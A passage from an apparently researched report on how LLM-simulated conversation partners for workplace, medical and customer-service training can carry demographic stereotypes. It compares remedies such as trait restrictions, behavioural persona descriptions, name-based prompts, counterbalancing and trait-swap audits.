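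However, practising with a caricature may prepare users poorly for real members of the group. A student who has interviewed ten simulated 80-year-olds, all of them forgetful, may be less prepared for a real one who is mentally sharp than a student who has interviewed none. A simulation can also replace the real meeting it was supposed to prepare the student for, especially when time is short.

Both sides have a point, and whether users should be able to set a demographic trait depends on the exercise. Age matters when a doctor has to discuss contraception with a 15-year-old whose mother is in the room, but in a talk about three late arrivals, Denise's age adds little except a cue for stereotypes.

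### Four kinds of restriction

A developer who wants some restriction has several options, which differ in how much they leave to the user.

| Rule | What a manager could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Describe Denise's lateness but not her age, gender or education | The model supplies a default person, and cues return through free text |
| Fixed menu | Pick an age, gender and job from a list | The list itself can contain stereotypes |
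| Traits only where the scenario needs them | Set her age for a talk about retirement but not for one about lateness | Someone has to judge the need |
| Assignment by the system | Choose the situation and get a partner the software picks | The partner may not resemble the employee the manager is about to meet |

The options in a demographic menu can unintentionally suggest a stereotype, as happened with Persona-L, a tool for simulating people with Down syndrome. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed a later version of the tool to ten caregivers and specialists. The highest age users could select was 40, because the team's data covered people aged 10 to 40. Several participants saw this limit as reflecting the outdated belief that people with Down syndrome die young.

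Participants also disagreed about the list of jobs. One thought only a few people with Down syndrome could work as waiters, and another said most of the young people she knew would not have an ordinary job. If the developers removed "waiter" in response, they might replace an unrealistic option with a new stereotype.

LivePerson, a customer-service software company, recommends something close to the third rule. Its guidance for writing simulated customers lists age, gender and occupation among the less useful traits "unless relevant to the scenario". A tool could enforce this by asking the author to explain in a sentence why the trait matters. Maria's return from maternity leave would pass easily. But people who hold a stereotype tend to think it relevant, so an administrator who believes that older women make skeptical buyers would say that a scenario about skepticism needs an older woman.

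Having the system assign traits avoids this problem. Belli and colleagues did this for their simulated users in crisis, drawing most traits at random within each level of suicide risk. System assignment suits a general course better than preparation for a particular meeting. The software could also combine the two rules by assigning traits by default and letting the author override them with a stated reason.

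### What platforms and governments restrict

Some rules from 2025 and 2026 limit AI characters, mostly by restricting who may use them and what the characters may do. China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Under these measures, providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, or generate content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, according to a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The summary mentions no limit on a character's gender, ethnicity or education. The measures exclude work assistants and educational services that involve no ongoing emotional interaction, so they probably don't apply to most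 tools for practising conversations.

Character.AI, a platform on which anyone can create a chatbot, has barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters since 25 November 2025, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

The role-play site JanitorAI comes closer to regulating traits. Its undated guidelines let creators give a character a sexuality or gender preference, but not program it to demean transgender people or people of a certain sexuality. The site's *Characters & Personas* page also bans all underage personas. This limits a demographic trait, but the policy appears alongside rules against sexual content and has little to do with stereotypes.

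Some companies have encouraged creators to choose traits freely. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) told them, "Your AI can look however you want it to look." The handbook came out before Meta's own caricatured profile, Liv, drew wide attention.

### Describing behaviour instead of a group

Developers can also change how they describe the partner. Most of the evidence for doing so comes from text that models write, so it applies to stereotyped portrayal, the second link of the chain, and not to what trainees learn.

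LivePerson advises authors to write down what a persona does. A simulated customer might ask the same question repeatedly until the answer is clear, or become cooperative once the agent acknowledges the inconvenience. Anger about a particular bill belongs in the scenario, so that it doesn't become part of the customer's character. Rewritten this way, Denise's persona prompt could read:

> You work in the company's warehouse. You taught two colleagues to use the scheduling app. You give one-sentence answers until your manager asks why you were late. If your manager interrupts you, you stop volunteering information.

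The prompt has no demographic label and is explicit about the app, so the model has less reason to guess. But behaviour can also hint at a demographic group. LivePerson's sample lines for a "Confused Customer" include "Oh, thank you so much, dear", which many readers will imagine an older woman saying.

Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, tested whether behavioural descriptions give better control over a persona. They wrote two versions of eight types of customer, such as an anxious one and a technophobe. One version used adjectives, a short description and sample phrases. The other specified how often the customer should do such things as ask questions, hedge and use polite phrases, and gave rules about what to do and avoid. Each customer talked to five customer-service agents about the same set of problems.

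To check whether the models followed the descriptions, the researchers ranked the customers by how often each was supposed to do something and by how often it did. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. If no two customers are tied,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of customers in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. Four customers who should hedge never, rarely, sometimes and often make six pairs. If the model swaps only "rarely" and "sometimes", τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a ranking unrelated to the description scores about 0. The table gives the average over the features tested, using a version of τ that allows for ties.

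| Model | Adjectives | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Behavioural descriptions worked better in six of the ten models and settings, but made almost no difference in Google's. The measure favours these descriptions, because only they specified all the rates that the researchers then counted. But the customers also became easier to tell apart in the same six on a second measure, based on patterns of letters in the text.

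With behavioural descriptions, however, some customers became formulaic, repeating "Thank you so much!" or starting sentences with "um". Customers defined mainly by what they didn't do, such as the busy one, remained hard to tell from the rest. The study compared behavioural descriptions with adjectives, not with demographic labels, so it doesn't show that they reduce stereotyping.

Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, used roles instead of demographics. Their method, CORUS, starts with about 10,000 posts from an online forum for people recovering from opioid addiction. The researchers sorted forum users into roles, including patients, caregivers and practitioners, and described each role's goals, behaviour and experiences. A model then rewrote 5,107 questions as each of these three might ask them. For example, a patient asking about withdrawal might mention being on their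 third day without sleep, and a caregiver might describe watching a son suffer.

GPT-4.1 judged 93% of the rewritten questions to be human-like, compared with 27% to 67% for simpler prompts. Human raters who checked a sample mostly agreed. But roles can also introduce stereotypes. The descriptions make patients and caregivers emotional and practitioners direct, so a model may portray every mother as emotional and every nurse as direct. Kaur and colleagues avoided demographic labels because they risk stereotyping, but didn't measure whether using roles reduced it.

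### Labels, names and interviews

If a scenario needs a demographic trait, the author still has to choose how to express it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* is the most direct comparison of the options. The researchers looked through 47 earlier papers for common kinds of persona prompt and found that they differed in two ways. The first was how the prompt signals the group:

- A name gives only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".
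- A label states the group, as in "a Hispanic woman".
- A category and label together read like a form, as in "a person of race Hispanic, and gender female".

The second was how the prompt gives the model its role. It can use the words "You are" or "Think of", or it can be written as an interview transcript. An interviewer asks about gender, the interviewee replies "I identify as 'female'", and the model continues as the interviewee.

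Combining the two gives nine kinds of prompt. The researchers tried them on five open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The personas covered men, women and non-binary people from five racial or ethnic groups, making 15 groups in all. For each prompt, a model wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios. The researchers counted marked words, measured how much the texts in each group varied in meaning, and checked which language each text was in.

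Names and interviews produced the fewest marked words in all five models and generally made the texts more varied. They also reduced the differences in marked words between groups. Fewer Black personas described themselves in terms of resilience and strength, and fewer personas from the non-White groups described themselves in terms of heritage and culture.

The change was largest for Hispanic personas, who sometimes answered in another language although every prompt was in English. When prompts to Gemma used a label, 36.5% of Hispanic self-descriptions were not in English after "You are" and 69.5% after "Think of". All were in English when the prompt used an interview or a name. But in the smallest Llama model, prompts with a label produced more non-English self-descriptions in an interview (12.6%) than after "You are" (8.3%).

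The models also answered 100 survey questions, which allowed a comparison with real Americans from eight of the groups. The distance between the two sets of answers is 0 for a perfect match, and random answers scored 0.25. In the best model, a small version of OLMo, interviews with a label reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12. Names left it at 0.14 in all three formats. Two of the larger models scored worse than random answers, mainly because they gave nearly all the probability to one option when real people disagreed.

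The results for names therefore have two possible explanations. A name may lead the model to portray a Hispanic woman more as an individual, or her being Hispanic may have less influence on the portrayal. The second explanation would fit other research, in which names rarely changed models' answers. It would make the persona less stereotyped but also less useful to a trainee who needs to practise with someone from that group.

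Names can also mislead. The models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. The researchers used titles to signal gender because first names can misgender people and leave out those who are non-binary.

CommCoach replaced names with placeholders, while this study replaced labels with names, both to reduce bias. The two approaches are compatible because a name gives the model more information than a placeholder but less than a label. A name can therefore add bias when it replaces a placeholder and reduce bias when it replaces a label.

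The researchers treated any difference between groups' self-descriptions as undesirable, although real groups may differ a little in how they describe themselves. They didn't test age, education or disability, and none of the tasks was a conversation. Still, a developer can easily try rewriting a persona prompt as an interview.

### Adding a life story

A detailed persona prompt leaves less for the model to fill in with stereotypes. For example, a persona called Denise could have a brother in Leeds, a half-finished electronics course and strong opinions about shift patterns. But someone has to write these details, and a model that writes them may add its own bias.

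Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this with about a million personas and six open-weight models. The simplest personas contained only census information, such as age, sex, race and state. In the next versions, a model added facts such as income and occupation, and then politics and hobbies. In the last version, the model wrote a free-form description. The researchers then had models answer questions as each persona.

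The more of a persona the model had written, the more its answers differed from real people's. In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election using a Llama model, the census personas came closest to the real result, while the personas with the most model-written detail voted Democratic in every state. Personas with more model-written detail also tended to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers* and had more positive descriptions. Asking the models to be neutral made no substantial difference, much as instructions did not fix GPT-3.5's exam answers.

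Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about life stories. His Berkeley dissertation uses base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that makes them helpful assistants. The method has four steps:

1. A base model answers an open request such as "Tell me about yourself", many times over, which produces a collection of first-person life stories.
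2. For each story, the researchers estimate how likely its narrator is to have various demographic traits.
3. They match the stories to real survey respondents. The strength of a match is the product of these probabilities. If a narrator is 80% likely to be a woman and 50% likely to be over 50, the match with a woman over 50 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
4. A base model reads the matched story and answers the survey as its narrator.

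The answers came closer to those in Pew Research Center's surveys than answers from existing persona methods did, including for under-represented groups.

The two studies may disagree because they create people in a different order. Li and colleagues' models began with the demographic traits and invented a person to fit them, which makes stereotypes more likely. Kang's method starts with the story, and the researchers look for the group afterwards. The type of model may matter too, since Kang argues that training a model to be an assistant suppresses the variety of real people's language.

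Both studies mainly compared answers to questions, so neither shows how a persona with a life story would behave in a difficult meeting. Base models are also harder to control than assistant models, which is a problem in a workplace product. Kang partly addresses this by having a base model write several possible replies and an assistant model choose one. A simpler option for a training company is to have a person write the details that matter, such as whether Denise can use the app.

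### Using real people's accounts

Persona-L takes its details from people who know the subject. Sun, Qin and colleagues collected accounts of life with Down syndrome from YouTube, the Canadian Down Syndrome Society and other advocacy sites, and sorted them into employment, education and family. The tool then works like this:

1. The user chooses an age, a gender, an occupation and one of the three themes.
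2. The user picks from a list of abilities, each with something that helps and something that hinders. Memory skills, for example, come with colour-coded labels as a help and complex information as a hindrance.
3. When the user asks a question, the software finds relevant passages in the accounts and adds them to the prompt.
4. GPT-4o mini answers as the persona, using those passages.

The third step, retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model something more specific than a label. The emphasis on abilities is meant to counter the habit of describing disabled people by what they can't do.

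The ten caregivers and specialists in Wu and colleagues' study confirmed much of the content was accurate, including the visual schedules, the checklists and the enthusiasm for Taylor Swift. But they found the personas too cheerful, articulate and wordy, and one participant said the personas simplified the emotional range of people with Down syndrome. Cheerfulness is a common stereotype of the group, so the personas' manner was stereotyped even though much of their content was accurate. The sources may have contributed to this cheerfulness, because people who post on advocacy sites probably choose encouraging stories.

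Wu and colleagues also added a stereotype detector. Three classifiers vote on each sentence the persona produces, and the tool highlights suspect sentences with an explanation from GPT-4, leaving the user to decide. The detector was right 82% of the time overall and almost perfect on stereotypes about Down syndrome. The Down syndrome result is weak evidence, because the test included only 34 such sentences and GPT-4 had written most of the examples from 30 originals. A detector that reads one sentence at a time will also miss stereotypes that show only across sentences, such as a persona that is always cheerful.

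In both studies, people tried the tool and gave their opinions, but the researchers didn't test whether it changed how anyone talked to a person with Down syndrome. They interviewed product professionals in the first study and caregivers and specialists in the second, but no people with Down syndrome.

### Making traits predict nothing

Counterbalancing adjusts the whole set of partners a trainee meets so that a demographic trait doesn't help the trainee predict behaviour. Any one partner may still be difficult or confused. This approach targets the fourth link, in which a response becomes a habit.

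The table shows a plan for a manager who will introduce a new scheduling app to simulated employees of two ages and two genders.

| Partner | First four sessions | Next four sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 58 | Confused by the app | Knows the app well |
| Woman, 30 | Knows the app well | Confused by the app |
| Man, 58 | Knows the app well | Confused by the app |
| Man, 30 | Confused by the app | Knows the app well |

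After four sessions, the manager has met one confused and one capable employee in each age group, and the same for each gender, so neither age nor gender alone predicts confusion. But the only older woman was confused and the only older man wasn't, so the manager could still learn a stereotype about older women. The next four sessions remove that pattern.

Full balance requires one conversation for each combination of behaviour and trait options, which here means 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Adding two levels of education makes it 16, which would take two hours and forty minutes at ten minutes each. A company could spread the combinations across its managers, but then each manager would see an unbalanced subset.

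Random assignment is easier but less reliable for any one trainee, who may see a misleading pattern by chance if they meet only a few partners.

Of these remedies, counterbalancing has the most relevant evidence from people in training. It removed racial bias in the shooting task, at least when participants could concentrate, but that result may not hold for conversations.

Counterbalancing also depends on the model playing each partner as planned. If it plays the capable woman of 58 as hesitant anyway, the conversations won't be balanced even if the plan is. Behavioural descriptions would help, because they tell the model exactly what each partner does.

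The method is hardest to use when trainees write their own scenarios. A manager preparing to talk to Bob about his bad attitude needs the simulated Bob to have one, so the software can't change that for balance. It could offer a second run in which a woman of a different age has the same problem, but a busy manager may skip it. The software could also track the manager's scenarios and suggest a different partner when the difficult ones start to share the same demographic traits.

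Medical simulations should keep some differences between groups. If a disease is more common in one ethnic group, students need to know that. A course can keep diagnoses realistic and still make simulated patients of every group equally likely to be anxious, talkative or rude.

### Comparing how a trainee treats different partners

A coach agent could address the third link, the trainee's own response, by comparing conversations to reveal habits that don't show in a single one. Suppose a manager has had the same talk with a 58-year-old employee and a 30-year-old one. The software could count the questions, interruptions and explanations in each, then point out that the manager asked the younger employee five questions and the older one two.

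The idea is plausible because AI feedback changed how people wrote in the studies of counsellors and of people comforting someone in distress. However, neither study included feedback about differences between groups.

A few conversations also make a poor sample. Suppose a manager treats all age groups alike and asks an average of five questions per conversation, with a standard deviation of two. After two conversations with each age group, the averages would differ by two or more questions about a third of the time by chance. A coach that reported every such gap would wrongly flag many managers. With eight conversations per group, a gap that large would occur only about one time in twenty.

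The comparison is meaningful only if the simulated partners behaved alike, because a confused employee needs more explanation at any age. The software should count without a language model where possible, because language models have given different feedback to different groups.

Privacy may be the greater obstacle. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that employers could use tools like CommCoach to evaluate or monitor people. A record of how each manager talks to older or Black employees would be especially sensitive, and managers who feared being monitored might practise only what looks good. Showing the comparison only to the trainee and then deleting it would reduce that risk.

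### Swapping one trait and comparing transcripts

Developers can check a simulated partner before any trainee meets it. In a trait-swap audit, they run the same scenario many times and change only one trait. For Denise, it could go like this:

1. The auditor writes the manager's lines in advance, so that they are the same in every run.
2. The model plays Denise at 58 in half of the runs and at 30 in the other half.
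3. The auditor removes any mention of age from the transcripts.
4. Readers who don't know her age record whether she seems confused, defensive or capable.
5. The auditor compares the averages and also how much the Denises of each age differ from one another, since flattening doesn't show in an average.

If Denise is confused in 40% of 20 runs with her age set to 58, and in 20% of 20 runs with it set to 30, the difference could easily be chance. The same percentages from 200 runs at each age would be convincing.

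Kaur and colleagues tested how advice changes when the user's role is swapped, by asking five models the same questions as a patient, a caregiver and a practitioner. Answers to patients and caregivers were 17% more supportive than answers to practitioners but contained 19% less knowledge. Extra support for someone in withdrawal is reasonable, but it needn't replace information. A coach agent could similarly give some managers more encouragement but less information than others.

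As this example shows, an audit can detect a difference, but deciding whether it is justified takes data on real people or a judgement about fairness. Neutral scripted lines also can't show whether the model would confirm a manager's low expectations, so auditors should repeat the test with condescending ones. Even a partner that passes both tests can leave a trainee with a stereotype, because an audit doesn't cover how trainees interpret the partner's behaviour.
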